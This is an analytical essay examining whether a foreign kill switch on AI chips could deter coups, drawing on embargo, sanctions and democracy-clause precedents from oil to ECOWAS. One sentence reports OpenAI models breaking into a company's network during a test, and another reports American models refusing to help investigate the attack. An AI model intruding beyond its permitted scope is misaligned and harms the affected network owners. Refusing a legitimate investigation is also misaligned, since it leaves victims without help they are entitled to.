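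The EU's plan to depend less on American technology looks at first like a response to the order. The Commission's package on technological sovereignty includes a new chips law and the Cloud and AI Development Act. The act would sort cloud and AI services into four levels. The lowest would require infrastructure in the EU, and the highest would require full control of the supply chain, without interference from non-EU countries. Government agencies would have to use higher levels for more sensitive work, and in some cases replace foreign services with European ones.

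But the order cannot have caused the package, which came first. The European Commission's *Commission proposes tech sovereignty package to strengthen Europe's digital autonomy and resilience* (2026) is dated 3 June, nine days before Lutnick's letter, and *EU Unveils Sweeping Tech Sovereignty Push, Balancing Autonomy with Openness* (Jahangir, 2026) reported that the Commission had already postponed the package several times. The two laws were proposals that the European Parliament and the member states could still change, and the order may have won them votes.

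The sums in the package include €200 billion for data centres by 2036 and €120 billion for semiconductors, but according to Open Future's *European Technological Sovereignty Package* (2026), they are mostly targets for what the EU hopes to mobilise from various sources. Chavez doubts that European ownership would help much anyway, because a European cloud company may still run on American chips, software and models.

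France had begun moving government institutions from American office software and search engines to local and open-source ones, according to Winearls in European Business Magazine. This is evidence that a government will pay to depend less on a supplier it distrusts, but because the move too began before the order, it is not evidence that the June cut-off made France pay more.

Sales figures for the months after June would be the best evidence, but they are hard to find. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026) on 3 August, five Democratic senators warned that customers in the US and abroad might hedge by adopting Chinese models. They reported that the share price of an unnamed Chinese AI lab roughly doubled after the order. Investors may have expected the lab to gain customers, but the price rise doesn't show whether it gained any.

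The senators also mention a company whose network OpenAI's models broke into during a test. In July, the company turned to a Chinese model because American models refused to help it investigate the attack. This was a loss of trust in American AI, but it was unrelated to the export order.

### The prosecutor's email

In February 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, because the court had issued an arrest warrant for the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. That spring, news organisations reported that Khan had lost his court email account, which Microsoft hosted.

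Who cut off Khan's email is still disputed. Fortune (2026) states that Microsoft cancelled the account. According to Chavez, Microsoft told the British Parliament that the court had made the decision, but later corrected this testimony as inaccurate. By then, reports had indicated that Microsoft had warned the court to disconnect Khan or lose its service entirely. If so, the court disconnected him because Microsoft left it little choice, and Microsoft acted because of the American sanctions, without Washington having to mention email.

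In October 2025 the German newspaper Handelsblatt reported that the court would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, which is made by a company owned by the German government. This is the clearest example in this section of a user dropping a supplier after a cut-off. Losing one account was enough to persuade an organisation with hundreds of employees, though it could also expect more sanctions as long as its warrant for Netanyahu stood. But office software is among the easiest things to replace. The court needed no scarce chips, and it could keep using its old software while it installed the new.

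Fortune traces European fears of a hidden kill switch in American technology to this incident. Henna Virkkunen, who presented the EU's package, said one of its aims was that nobody should have a kill switch over Europe's critical systems. The cut-off affected one man, but it probably influenced a legislative proposal covering 27 countries a year later. It wasn't the only influence, since Virkkunen also complained about an American law that lets the US government demand data stored in Europe.

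American cloud companies are trying to keep these customers. Microsoft has promised to challenge in court any order to suspend its European operations, and it keeps a copy of its code in Switzerland that European partners could use if it had to stop service. Amazon runs a separate European cloud with staff who live in the EU. These arrangements may slow a cut-off but cannot prevent one, because American law overrides the contracts. They let customers hedge with the supplier's help while still buying American, which weakens the switch for its holder.

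### Starlink in Ukraine

Ukraine's army has depended on Starlink, a satellite internet service run by the American company SpaceX, since the first weeks of Russia's invasion in 2022. In February 2023 SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said the company had taken steps to stop Ukraine from using the service to control drones. No American official had ordered this. As Chavez notes, SpaceX controlled the service and set the terms itself.

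In February 2025, Reuters reported that American negotiators had raised the possibility of cutting off Ukraine's access to Starlink if it did not agree to a deal on its minerals. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, called the report false. True or not, the report gave Ukraine and its European supporters a strong reason to look for another supplier.

Ukraine had little to replace Starlink with. Germany was paying for a service from the French satellite operator Eutelsat, but in April 2025 Eutelsat had fewer than 1,000 terminals in Ukraine, compared with about 50,000 for Starlink. Even after a restriction and a reported threat, Eutelsat's service was only about 2% of the size of Starlink's. Ukraine could not do without satellite internet while it waited for Europe to launch more satellites. An army at war may be an extreme case, but a usurper who needs AI to run his police would also find it hard to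 wait.

### Wanting to leave and being able to

The claim that a kill switch works only once depends on a user who has been cut off wanting to replace the supplier and managing to do so quickly. The court wanted a replacement and quickly found one. Ukraine had strong reasons to replace its supplier but could not. The allies who lost Mythos mostly asked for guarantees, at least in public, because no European company offered anything as good. The three cases differ in how hard the technology was to replace, which fits the estimates of rebuild time better than it fits a general rule that every switch works only once.

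But the allies' patience is weak evidence of how a usurper would behave. Washington had no quarrel with Britain or Canada in June, so they could hope to become trusted partners again. A usurper whose compute was shut down because he seized power could hope for that only if he gave up power. He would have much more reason than an ally to break the locks or buy chips elsewhere, whatever they cost.

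If the shutdown succeeds and the plotters fall, their successors' position would be closer to that of the allies. They might resent the damage but still keep the locked chips, particularly if the locks had just saved their constitution. The switch's survival would then depend more on who governs the host country afterwards than on the shutdown itself.

A country can also ask for access now while building an alternative. The Economist compares the June order with the McMahon Act of 1946, which ended American nuclear cooperation with all foreign countries. These included Britain, which had shared its early research with the Americans during the war. Britain kept asking for cooperation while it built its own bomb, which it tested in 1952. The United States restored full cooperation in 1958, after Britain had tested a hydrogen bomb. In 1963, Britain agreed to buy American Polaris missiles to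 carry its warheads.

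## Did earlier embargoes work only once?

The cut-offs of American technology are too recent to show whether a supplier can use the same threat again ten years later. Embargoes on oil, gas and metals have a longer record. In the three best-known cases, the supplier withheld its goods at least twice, and China still benefits from a threat it first carried out in 2010.

### Arab oil

In October 1973, during a war between Israel and its neighbours, Arab oil producers began cutting output and stopped deliveries to the United States and the Netherlands. They demanded that Israel leave the territory it had occupied in 1967. Oil prices roughly quadrupled within three months. The embargo on the United States lasted five months, and when it ended Israel still held most of the territory. The producers did get smaller concessions. Japan and the European Community publicly moved closer to the Arab position,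 and Washington brokered an Israeli withdrawal from the Suez Canal.

The same producers had tried an embargo in June 1967 and given up within three months. American oilfields had spare capacity then, so the United States could cover much of the shortfall. By 1973 that capacity was gone. The threat had grown stronger since its first use because buyers had burned more oil every year.

After the 1973 oil embargo, industrial countries founded the International Energy Agency to prepare for another. Its members must hold emergency reserves and act together when supplies fail. The reserves must cover 90 days of net imports, so they would last for more than half of a five-month embargo even if no foreign oil arrived. Just Security's *Combatting AI Coercion and the Unexpected Climate Dividend* recommends that countries dependent on foreign AI copy the agency.

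The United States did not become less dependent on imported oil for some time. Net imports rose from about 35% of the oil it used in 1973 to 47% in 1977, fell to 27% in 1985, and reached 60% in 2005. Arab governments have not repeated the embargo, even in years when the United States imported a larger share of its oil than in 1973, probably because they had come to need American customers and, in the Gulf, American protection. The reserves have not made the Gulf unimportant either. According to Just Security, the International Energy Agency called the disruption of shipping through the Strait of Hormuz during the recent conflict with Iran the largest in the history of the oil market.

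### Russian gas

Russia interrupted gas deliveries to Europe in January 2006 and again in January 2009, both times during a price dispute with Ukraine. The second interruption lasted about two weeks and left homes in south-eastern Europe without heating. European countries kept buying Russian gas after both interruptions. In 2011 the Nord Stream pipeline began to carry gas from Russia directly to Germany, and by 2021 Russia supplied about 45% of the European Union's gas imports.

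In the second half of 2021 Russia's state-controlled gas exporter, Gazprom, met its contracts but sold little beyond them, and President Putin offered more gas if Germany approved a second Baltic pipeline. After invading Ukraine in February 2022, Russia demanded payment in roubles and cut off Poland and Bulgaria when they refused. It reduced the flow through Nord Stream in June and stopped it around the end of August. The Kremlin's spokesman blamed Western sanctions and said full deliveries would not resume until they were lifted.

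The EU kept its sanctions and went on arming Ukraine. The price of gas briefly passed €300 per megawatt-hour, more than ten times its usual level before 2021. But within about a year Europe had made up for most of the missing gas by importing liquefied gas by ship, buying more from Norway and using less. Germany had no terminal for liquefied gas when the war began, and opened one less than ten months later. Russia's share of EU gas imports fell to an estimated 13% in 2025, and the EU has passed a law to end the rest by late 2027.

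Russia's gas cutoffs come closest to supporting the single-use claim, yet the buyers left only after the third interruption. They could treat the first two as side effects of someone else's dispute. In 2022, during a war, Russia withheld gas to change the buyers' own policy, and they had no reason to think it wouldn't do so again. Russia's purpose seems to have mattered more than the interruption itself.

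### Chinese rare earths

Rare earths are a group of 17 metals, some of which go into the strong magnets in electric cars, wind turbines and weapons. In 2010, China got Japan to release a detained trawler captain within days by halting rare earth exports to Japan. Japan then spent fifteen years trying to protect itself against another halt.

Days after the embargo ended, the state agency JOGMEC oversaw a $250 million deal between the trading house Sojitz and the Australian miner Lynas that promised Japan rare earths in exchange for equity and loans, according to New Security Beat (2024). China's share of Japan's rare-earth imports has since fallen from 90% to 60%, according to Adnkronos' *Japan Struggling to Reduce Rare Earth Dependence on China* (2026). Customs data that Argus Media reported around the end of 2022 put the share at more than two-thirds. Davis and Notoya's *How Japan built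 a rare-earth supply chain without China* presents the effort as a model for other countries, but Japan still depends on the Chinese supply chain as well as the one it built.

Mining was easier to replace than processing. RUSI's *Japan’s Responses to China’s Supply Chain Dominance* credits Japan with helping to reduce China's share of world rare-earth mining from 95% to 60%, but China still does nearly 90% of the processing. For the magnet metals, International Energy Agency figures quoted in The National's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026) put China's share in 2024 at 60% of mining and 91% of refining.

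The market is also too small to attract many competitors. Argus Media reports that Japan's rare-earth imports cost ¥9.77 billion (around $70 million) in June 2022, when prices were high. One 100-megawatt data centre can earn about that much in ten days. China therefore loses little income when it withholds rare earths, and when it sells freely again, it can make new mines elsewhere unprofitable. Prices collapsed after their peak in 2011, and the American miner Molycorp filed for bankruptcy in 2015. Lynas survived, which New Security Beat attributes to the Japanese money.

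China used its control of rare earths again in April 2025, responding to President Trump's tariffs by requiring export licences for seven of the metals and for magnets made from them. Within weeks Ford had to close a plant in Chicago for several days, and Suzuki stopped making its Swift car in Japan, reportedly because it lacked parts containing rare earths. Suzuki was affected even though Japan had spent fifteen years preparing for such a shortage.

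In October China went much further. Foreign companies would have needed Chinese permission to export goods made outside China if Chinese materials made up more than 0.1% of them, according to Antena 3's *China suspendă mai multe restricții în exportul de pământuri rare*. Trump threatened a 100% tariff and a ban on sales of critical software, according to Tom's Hardware's *China suspends rare-earth export control measures*. At the end of the month he and President Xi agreed on a truce in Busan, South Korea.

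China suspended the October rules for a year. The United States lowered its average tariff on Chinese goods from 57% to 47%, according to Antena 3. It also reportedly delayed a rule that would have extended its export restrictions to companies half-owned by blacklisted firms, according to Clark Hill's *China Hits "Pause" On Rare-Earth Export Controls* (2025). China therefore won concessions for suspending its larger threat while keeping the smaller one, the licences introduced in April, in force.

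After Busan, China also suspended its December 2024 ban on exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. China produced 99% of the world's gallium in 2024, and *China suspends ban on rare earth exports to the U.S* (Tom's Hardware, November 2025) reported that no Western project was likely to reach a useful scale within twelve months. In November 2026 China extended the suspension only until 27 January 2027, according to *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (Voice of America, 2026). The pause in the October rules now ends on 10 January, according to *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (The Straits Times). These suspensions work rather like an expiring licence, because Beijing can restore the restrictions by letting a date pass.

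China can also deliver less than it promises without announcing anything. A former American official told The National that people in the US government think it has done so, particularly with critical minerals.

Japan is still trying to end its dependence on Chinese rare earths. According to Caixin Global (2026), Lynas agreed in March 2026 to reserve 75% of its heavy rare-earth oxides for Japan, which leaves a quarter for every other country that wants to avoid China. Europe replaced most of its Russian gas in about a year, but Japan has not replaced Chinese refining in fifteen years. This difference mostly explains why China can use its threat again and Russia largely can't.

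### Do threats work better than sanctions?

These cases provide little evidence about threats that succeed without being carried out, which political scientists have studied in larger collections of economic sanctions cases. In *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion*, Drezner (2003) examined 195 cases in which the United States threatened or imposed sanctions to change another country's policy on trade, labour rights or the environment. He counted a case as a success if the other country made significant concessions and carried them out.

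| Aim of the sanctions | Only threatened | Success rate | Imposed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade | 71 | 56% | 15 | 33% |
| Labour rights | 26 | 58% | 7 | 0% |
| Environment | 38 | 92% | 38 | 53% |
| All | 135 | 67% | 60 | 42% |

The gap between 67% and 42% overstates the advantage of threats over imposed sanctions, which matters to a holder that hopes never to use its switch. The table counts a threat that failed and led to sanctions only as an imposed sanction, so the 67% leaves out many of the threats that failed. If every sanction followed a threat, as Drezner's description of the American procedures suggests, then 90 of 195 threats succeeded without sanctions being imposed. That is 46%, only slightly higher than the 42% for imposed sanctions.

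*Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi, 2014) describes a larger collection of 1,412 cases. Governments imposed sanctions in 845 of them and only threatened sanctions in the other 567. If negotiated settlements count as successes, the target gave way in 262 of the cases that ended with a threat (46%) and in 314 of those with sanctions (37%). But some of the 845 sanctions followed threats that had failed, so the true success rate of threats is between 19% and 46%. All these rates count 388 cases with an open or unknown outcome as failures, so they are probably too low.

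The same data offer some support for a shared switch. On a stricter definition of success, which requires the target to give in at least partly, sanctions by several countries worked 51% of the time, compared with 31% for those by a single country.

*When Do (Imposed) Economic Sanctions Work?*, by Hovi, Huseby and Sprinz, explains why sanctions should rarely work once the threat of them has failed. A target may ignore a threat because it doesn't believe the sender, because it would rather suffer the sanctions than give in, or because it expects sanctions whatever it does. If the target has judged correctly, imposing the sanctions will not change its mind. They can work only if the target has misjudged the sender's resolve, the damage sanctions would do, or its chance of relief if it gave in, and then discovers its mistake.

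Their example of misjudged resolve is from 1933, when the Soviet Union tried six British citizens for offences including sabotage and espionage despite a British threat of economic action. Britain then banned most Soviet imports, and Moscow released the last two prisoners within about three months. Plotters who think a foreign government is bluffing, or that the lock on their chips doesn't work, might likewise give up after a shutdown, but those who expected the shutdown and went ahead probably would not.

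Hovi and colleagues also point out that sanctions can succeed without changing anyone's mind, by making it impossible for the target to carry on. Some researchers think this happened in Iraq, where sanctions deprived Saddam Hussein of the money and materials he needed to rebuild his weapons programmes. A shutdown that stopped a power grab after deterrence had failed would succeed in the same way.

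Drezner (1999), in *The Sanctions Paradox*, adds that expectations of future disputes affect how sanctions work. A government is more willing to threaten an adversary than an ally, but an adversary concedes less because it fears that giving in will weaken it in the next dispute. The United Nations' sanctions after Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990 cost Iraq about half its pre-war national product, and Saddam still refused to leave. Soon afterwards, the United States withheld $10 billion in loan guarantees from Israel, a close ally, and a new Israeli government agreed to stop building new settlements in the occupied territories.

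A usurper would probably behave more like Iraq. He could expect years of conflict with any foreign government that had tried to stop him, and giving in once would invite more demands. But Drezner predicts that a target will make moderate concessions even to an adversary if a cut-off hurts it far more than the sender. China's gains at Busan fit this prediction, since rare earths earn China little and American factories can't do without them.

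Walentek, Broere and colleagues (2021), in *Success of economic sanctions threats*, also found in the data of Morgan and colleagues that threats succeed more often when the target expects sanctions to be expensive. Compared with imposed sanctions, threats did best between countries with close diplomatic ties and when the sender was a democracy. America's allies would meet both conditions if they held a kill switch, unless the usurper broke off the alliances first.

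### Why successful threats leave few traces

A government that gives in to a private threat has little reason to tell anyone, and the government that made the threat may not want to embarrass an ally. Drezner notes that such disputes may also end too quickly to produce many documents, and that the documents are often secret. Failed sanctions, however, can stay in the news for decades. Most earlier research relied on a collection of 116 cases, only five of which had ended at the threat stage.

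The recorded success rate depends on how thoroughly researchers search for cases. For the 1990s, one standard list recorded five cases of Russia sanctioning other countries, 40% of which succeeded. Drezner searched the same period for threats as well as sanctions and found 39 cases, 59% of which succeeded. Morgan and colleagues searched newspapers and news digests, so they too will have missed threats that stayed private.

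Some failures also leave no record, as when a government drops the idea of a threat because it expects to be ignored, or makes an empty threat in private and then forgets about it. The evidence therefore understates how many threats succeed, but it may not understate the success rate. Deterrence is harder to measure, because plotters who are frightened off leave nothing a researcher could count, whereas a country that changes its labour laws under pressure leaves the new laws as evidence.

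### Did chip controls speed up Chinese chipmaking?

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. The restrictions have not disabled the chips and machines already in China, which has had four years to respond.

Critics say the controls have pushed China to build its own industry. The Cipher Brief concluded in a review of their first three years that the controls had encouraged self-reliance. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told Xi in February 2025 that he was leading more than 2,000 companies in an effort to make China over 70% self-sufficient across the chip supply chain by 2028. Chinese spending on chipmaking equipment rose by more than 53% in early 2025, although total investment in chips fell slightly.

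Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* argued in April 2026 that controls on hardware alone will largely fail to slow Chinese AI, since smugglers get around them and developers such as DeepSeek have learned to do more with less computing. This is a different objection, because smuggling chips or needing fewer of them does not make a country better at producing them.

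Defenders of the controls reply that China would have built its own industry anyway. China had already been subsidising chipmakers for eight years when the controls began. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project told The Cipher Brief that Ren's target might be realistic for older chips but not for the advanced ones that run AI. James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security said that a lack of advanced manufacturing equipment is holding China back, and that the United States should enforce its controls on that equipment more strictly.

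Both sides have a point, because the two kinds of control have opposite effects on Huawei. Keeping out Nvidia's chips gives Huawei customers, while keeping out chipmaking machines limits how many chips it can make for them. The controls have clearly increased China's effort, but the results are still modest. Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 has Huawei producing less than 4% as much computing capacity as Nvidia. That does not suggest the controls created a serious rival, although nobody can observe what Huawei would be making without them.

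The controls may have changed Chinese policy more than Chinese production. By November 2025 Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to roughly zero, according to Tom's Hardware, partly because Beijing had told its largest technology companies not to buy. If a supplier relents, its customers may want to return but their government may not let them, as happened later with the H200.

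### From fuel to chips

Oil and gas are used up when burned, so an embargo hurts as soon as reserves run low. A chip keeps working for years, so a host that loses only new deliveries has time to look for another source, as China has done since 2022. An expiring licence removes that time, because the chips then need regular renewals to keep working, much as a power station needs regular deliveries of gas.

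A reserve of chips would help less than a reserve of oil, because oil is just as useful after ten years in storage, while stored chips fall behind each new generation. Under a design like Petrie's, the host also can't store licences in advance. It could still keep a smaller reserve of unlocked chips for the army, the police and the ministries, and a usurper might need little more than that.

The oil embargo of 1973 was also easier to get around than a lock on a chip would be. Oil companies sent non-Arab oil to the countries under embargo and Arab oil to everyone else, which spread the shortage fairly evenly. A lock stays on a chip wherever the chip is sent. But a host can rent computing power abroad over the internet within days if another country will sell it, whereas Germany needed months to build a gas terminal.

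The seller's position also differs. Russia lost income on every cubic metre of gas it withheld. The holder of a kill switch has already been paid for the chips it disables, so it loses only future sales and may find a shutdown easier to sustain. The host would find this more offensive than an ordinary embargo, because a foreign government would have disabled something the host had bought. It would probably want to end its dependence at least as much as Europe did in 2022, but if replacing the chips takes as long as replacing Chinese refineries, it will have to keep asking for licences.

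## Have outside threats prevented coups before?

Embargoes and sanctions usually aim to change a government's policy, whereas a foreign kill switch used to threaten anyone planning a coup would have to stop them from taking power at all. The closest precedent is a group of treaties in which countries promise to punish whoever overthrows one of their governments. In one case a neighbour also cut off most of the electricity to a country whose army had just seized power, which is about as close as any response to a coup has come to a kill switch.

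### How a democracy clause works

Political scientists call such a promise a democracy clause. Wobig (2013), in *Regional regimes for the defense of democracy and coups d'etat*, uses the term only for treaties whose penalties for overthrowing a democracy include suspension from the organisation. Eight regional organisations had one when he wrote. The best known are the African Union and the Organization of American States (OAS).

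The African Union's founding treaty bars governments that took power unconstitutionally from the Union's activities. A charter the Union adopted in 2007 also forbids coup leaders to stand in the election meant to restore democracy. The Inter-American Democratic Charter of 2001 lets two-thirds of the members of the Organization of American States suspend a country after an "unconstitutional interruption of the democratic order".

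Suspension alone does little more than exclude a junta from meetings. The heavier penalties come from governments and banks that refuse recognition, aid and loans. Honduras faced nearly all of these penalties after soldiers seized President Manuel Zelaya in June 2009 and left him in Costa Rica. The OAS suspended the country, no government recognised the new leadership, and Wobig cites an estimate that sanctions may have cost $2 billion. Zelaya never returned to office. The new leaders held out for five months until an election in November, and within two years most countries had recognised the winner.

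The Honduran plotters also tried to make the coup look legal. Congress accepted a resignation letter that Zelaya had supposedly signed three days earlier, and the interim president called the change "an absolutely legal transition". Wobig concludes from his case studies of Honduras, Mali and Thailand that coup leaders consider democracy clauses when they choose allies and justify themselves. A kill switch tied to visible breaches of the constitution would give plotters the same reason to forge documents that make a coup look legal.

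Leaders agree to these clauses largely because they fear their own generals and want foreign backing against them. An elected government might accept a foreign kill switch for the same reason. But a president who punishes a coup in a neighboring country also protects himself, because he discourages his own officers from trying one. The Dutch or Japanese government would have less of that motive to act against a usurper in Washington.

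### Did coups become rarer?

Wobig compared countries with and without a democracy clause between 1991 and 2008. Those with one were less likely to experience a coup attempt, and attempts there were less likely to succeed. He calls the effect promising "if not yet dispositive", because the evidence varies widely from case to case. In *Do democracy clauses matter?*, Genna and Hiroi (2015) studied 40 regional organisations and also found fewer coups in those with clauses. They think economic integration helps, because it gives neighbouring countries more reason to act and plotters more to lose.

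Because neither comparison is an experiment, a clause can get credit for a change that came before it. Countries whose generals have already lost interest in coups are more likely to sign such a treaty. In the most praised success of the 1990s, pressure from neighbouring countries and the United States helped persuade General Lino Oviedo to back down after he defied Paraguay's president in 1996. The Economist credited the trade bloc Mercosur with saving Paraguay from military rule, but Mercosur had no democracy clause at the time and adopted one in response to the crisis.

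*Combating Coups D'État In Africa, 1950–2014* (Powell, Lasley and Schiel, 2016) found a clear decline in African coups and concluded that the African Union deterred them even where it seemed to have little leverage. A theory of deterrence doesn't easily explain this, because penalties should work best where they hurt most. Officers may care about recognition for its own sake, or something else may have been making coups rarer.

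The decline did not last. *The African Union as a norm entrepreneur on military coups d’état* (2014) counts 88 successful coups in Africa between 1952 and 2012. Of these, 63 happened before 1990 and 10 after July 2000, when African governments meeting in Lomé agreed to ban coups and impose sanctions on regimes that took power through them. ADF Magazine (2026), which the US military publishes, counts 11 more since 2020. The two counts may differ in what they include, so their rates can be compared only roughly.

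| Period | Successful coups in Africa | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1952–1989 | 63 | 1.7 |
| 1990 to mid-2000 | 15 | 1.4 |
| Mid-2000 to 2012 | 10 | 0.8 |
| 2020–2025 | 11 | 1.8 |

In September 2017, *Silent Guns* (Schiel and Powell, 2017) reported two full years without a coup attempt. Three years later, the rate of attempts was rising back toward its Cold War level, although the same anti-coup rules were in force. Either the rules had never done much to prevent coups, or plotters had stopped believing they would be enforced.

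They had some reason for disbelief. Wobig found that between 2000 and when he wrote, organisations punished every successful coup covered by a clause, or held back only after a promise of early elections. Exceptions soon followed. After the Egyptian army removed the elected president in 2013, Washington avoided the word "coup" and aid continued, according to *Democratic versus Authoritarian Coups*. The African Union suspended Egypt but readmitted it a year later, when the general who had led the takeover won an election that the Union's own charter should have barred him from contesting. In 2021 it did not suspend Chad when a military council installed the dead president's son.

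### After the soldiers have won

Punishment that fails to prevent a coup may still shorten the life of the resulting government. Thyne, Powell and colleagues (2018) argued in *Even Generals Need Friends* that governments formed by coups fall sooner when they face hostile reactions at home and abroad. They found tentative evidence that the reactions of individual states mattered most during the Cold War and those of international organisations afterwards.

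A junta can fall sooner without democracy returning. In Burkina Faso, Paul-Henri Damiba overthrew the elected president in January 2022 and lasted eight months before another officer, Ibrahim Traoré, overthrew him. A study of how long coup leaders survive would record Damiba's fall as quick. But *Understanding the Resurgence of Coups in West Africa* reports that Traoré has since dissolved the electoral commission and said he will not go back to barracks.

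Foreign governments have also forgiven coups fairly easily. Nikolay Marinov and Hein Goemans explain in Good Authority that since the 1990s donors have withheld aid from new regimes that fail to schedule elections quickly. This gives a junta a reason to announce a date. In January 2022 the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS) closed its members' borders with Mali and froze Malian assets because the junta was putting off elections. It lifted most of those sanctions in July in return for a new timetable, and the junta later postponed the promised vote indefinitely. A holder that restored a usurper's licences in return for a promised election would be making the same trade, and the usurper could use the months before the vote to look for other chips.

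### Niger and Benin

ECOWAS has gone further than other regional organisations in threatening force. In January 2017 its troops entered the Gambia after Yahya Jammeh lost an election and refused to leave office. Ginsburg recounts in *Democracies and International Law* that Jammeh had taken power in a coup at 29 and ruled for 22 years. Yet he went into exile within days. His army was tiny, and Senegal surrounds the country on every side except the coast.

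That success did not prevent a coup in Niger. On 26 July 2023 the elected president, Mohamed Bazoum, was locked in his residence by his own guards, and their commander, Abdourahamane Tchiani, took power. Four days later ECOWAS gave the junta a week to reinstate Bazoum and said it might otherwise use force. ECOWAS also closed the borders and froze Niger's assets. Nigeria, which had supplied about 70% of Niger's electricity, cut off the supply.

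The week passed and ECOWAS sent no troops. Nigeria's senate had urged its president to find a peaceful solution, and the juntas in Mali and Burkina Faso had said they would treat an attack on Niger as a declaration of war on themselves. ECOWAS lifted most of its sanctions in February 2024, with Tchiani still in power.

The power cut is the part most relevant to a kill switch. Nigeria immediately cut off electricity that the whole country needed and withheld it for months, but the usurper stayed in power. He needed a few hundred loyal soldiers to keep Bazoum locked up, and they did not depend on the Nigerian grid. So *q*, the chance that the shutdown stops the power grab, was low from the first day, although the shutdown did great damage to ordinary people. A compute shutdown would work better only if the usurper depended on the machines to hold power.

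Benin had a different outcome. On 7 December 2025 soldiers seized the state broadcaster and announced that they had deposed President Patrice Talon, but they had not captured him, and his government asked for help. Obasi's *A Foiled Coup in Benin, and a Win for ECOWAS and Nigeria* reports that Nigerian aircraft struck the plotters' positions the same day, ECOWAS sent troops, and the government said within hours that the coup had failed. African Business' *Nigeria flexes muscles with Benin coup intervention* (2025) calls the response the first military intervention to stop a coup under a 1999 ECOWAS protocol.

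The rules covered both countries, so they do not explain the difference. According to a policy guide from the Council on Foreign Relations, reversing a coup usually takes fast action and depends on how much support and control the ousted leader keeps. Talon was free and most of his army was loyal, whereas Bazoum was a prisoner and Niger's army command had sided with the plotters within a day. If a kill switch holder spends two weeks consulting its allies, the plotters could easily have captured the leader and won over the army command by then, as they did in Niger.

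There are too few cases to tell whether ECOWAS's empty threat of 2023 weakened later ones. No soldiers took power in an ECOWAS country for more than two years after it, which would be surprising if deterrence had collapsed. Then an army coup succeeded in Guinea-Bissau in November 2025, and the attempt in Benin came eleven days later. Singh (2022), in *The Myth of the Coup Contagion*, found no evidence during an earlier cluster that one coup sets off the next. The Benin plotters may have remembered Niger and expected another bluff, but nobody has published their reasoning. If they did expect a bluff, they misjudged ECOWAS, which was able to fight even though it had not done so in Niger.

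### Collier's guarantee

Democracy clauses threaten coup plotters. In his book *Wars, Guns, and Votes* (2009), the Oxford economist Paul Collier proposed that outsiders should also put pressure on the president. Powerful countries would promise small, poor states that they would reverse any coup against a properly elected government, by force if necessary, and would withdraw the promise if the government then stole an election.

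Collier doubts that cutting aid would stop a president from rigging a vote, because cheating roughly triples the time he can expect to stay in office. Such a president fears his own army. In the year before Collier wrote, coups had removed four African presidents and elections had removed none. In Senegal in 2000, for example, President Abdou Diouf accepted an election defeat because, Collier says, the army had threatened a coup if he stole the vote. Withdrawing protection against coups also does more than never having offered it, since every officer in the country would take the withdrawal as a signal.

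This works much like a veto exercised by withholding licences. In both cases the foreign government supplies something the ruler needs and stops when he breaks the rules, so it never has to attack him. Collier's guarantee could also be used again after being withdrawn, because the same countries can offer it to the next elected government. Its weakness is that it relies on local officers to punish the ruler, and they may do nothing or do something worse than he did. A kill switch would do the damage directly and would not hand power to anyone in particular.

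The evidence that a promise of rescue deters coups is weak. Australia flew 2,000 troops into East Timor overnight to protect its government, and Collier suspects that announcing this in advance would have made the flight unnecessary. *The Security Challenge in Conflict-Prone Countries* (Collier, Chauvet and Hegre, 2009) reports that Britain guaranteed Sierra Leone's security with only 80 foreign soldiers in the country and a commitment to fly in more. Collier's largest case is the French guarantee to former colonies in West Africa from the 1960s to the 1990s. *War, Guns and Votes* (Green, 2009) reports that he credits it with cutting the risk of conflict by about 75%. But that figure measures conflict rather than coups, and the former French colonies had many coups in those years. Dahomey, now Benin, had five between 1963 and 1972. France put down a coup in Gabon in 1964 but let many others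 stand, so officers had good reason to think France would not reverse theirs.

The anthropologist Mike McGovern, who had recommended intrusive foreign oversight for Liberia and Sierra Leone, attacked the plan in Boston Review. His best objection is that withdrawing protection would mostly encourage officers to stage coups. Many foreigners approved of a 2005 coup in Mauritania because its leader held clean elections and stepped down, but in 2008 some of his colleagues overthrew the president who had won them. McGovern also knew of no evidence that officers in poor countries have better intentions than politicians. He asked who would judge whether a vote was fair, and whether outsiders would have encouraged American generals to act after the disputed presidential election of 2000.

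Collier answered the charge of double standards by arguing that being unable to do much about a stolen election in Russia is no reason to tolerate one in Guinea-Bissau, just as doctors do not stop treating curable diseases because others are incurable. In his Boston Review reply to critics, he rejected the comparison with colonialism because peacekeeping is temporary and voters in democracies do not want an empire. He did not respond there to the point about Mauritania. In an earlier article in Dawn, he had called coups like the one in Guinea "unguided missiles" and wanted to harness them, thereby conceding that their outcomes are unpredictable.

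The question of who judges is harder for a kill switch than for Collier's plan, in which the guarantors are rich countries judging small ones. MacAskill's eight allies would be judging the United States, which protects most of them and could retaliate forcefully against a shutdown.

### Grabs by leaders already in office

Most of these rules treat the sitting government as the victim. According to a blog post from the European University Institute, Latin American organisations are strongly biased this way, partly because of the region's history of coups. The presidents who decide on a suspension are also colleagues of the accused. The EU-LAC Foundation's *Regional Organisations and Mechanisms for Democracy Protection in Latin America* finds that governments have designed the procedures to leave themselves ample discretion.

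Guinea shows the bias within a single country. In 2020 President Alpha Condé pushed through a new constitution and used it to run for a third term, and ECOWAS did not punish him. When soldiers removed him in September 2021, it suspended Guinea within days. Yet the African Union's charter also forbids constitutional changes that block a democratic transfer of power. Condé's change took months and included a referendum, so there was no obvious day on which to act.

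Outsiders have been slow to respond even when a self-coup had a clear date, as in Tunisia, where President Kais Saied suspended parliament on 25 July 2021. According to an essay from Harvard's Belfer Center, the United States cut military aid only gradually and by half, which was too little to change the army's calculations. The same essay cites Brazil in 2022, where American pressure reportedly convinced the generals not to back Jair Bolsonaro's attempts to stay in power. The warning came before the generals had committed themselves, and it was aimed at people whose help Bolsonaro needed. Brazil is only one case, and the evidence comes from press reports, but it fits the earlier argument that a threat may deter followers when it cannot deter their leader.

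### When punished states leave

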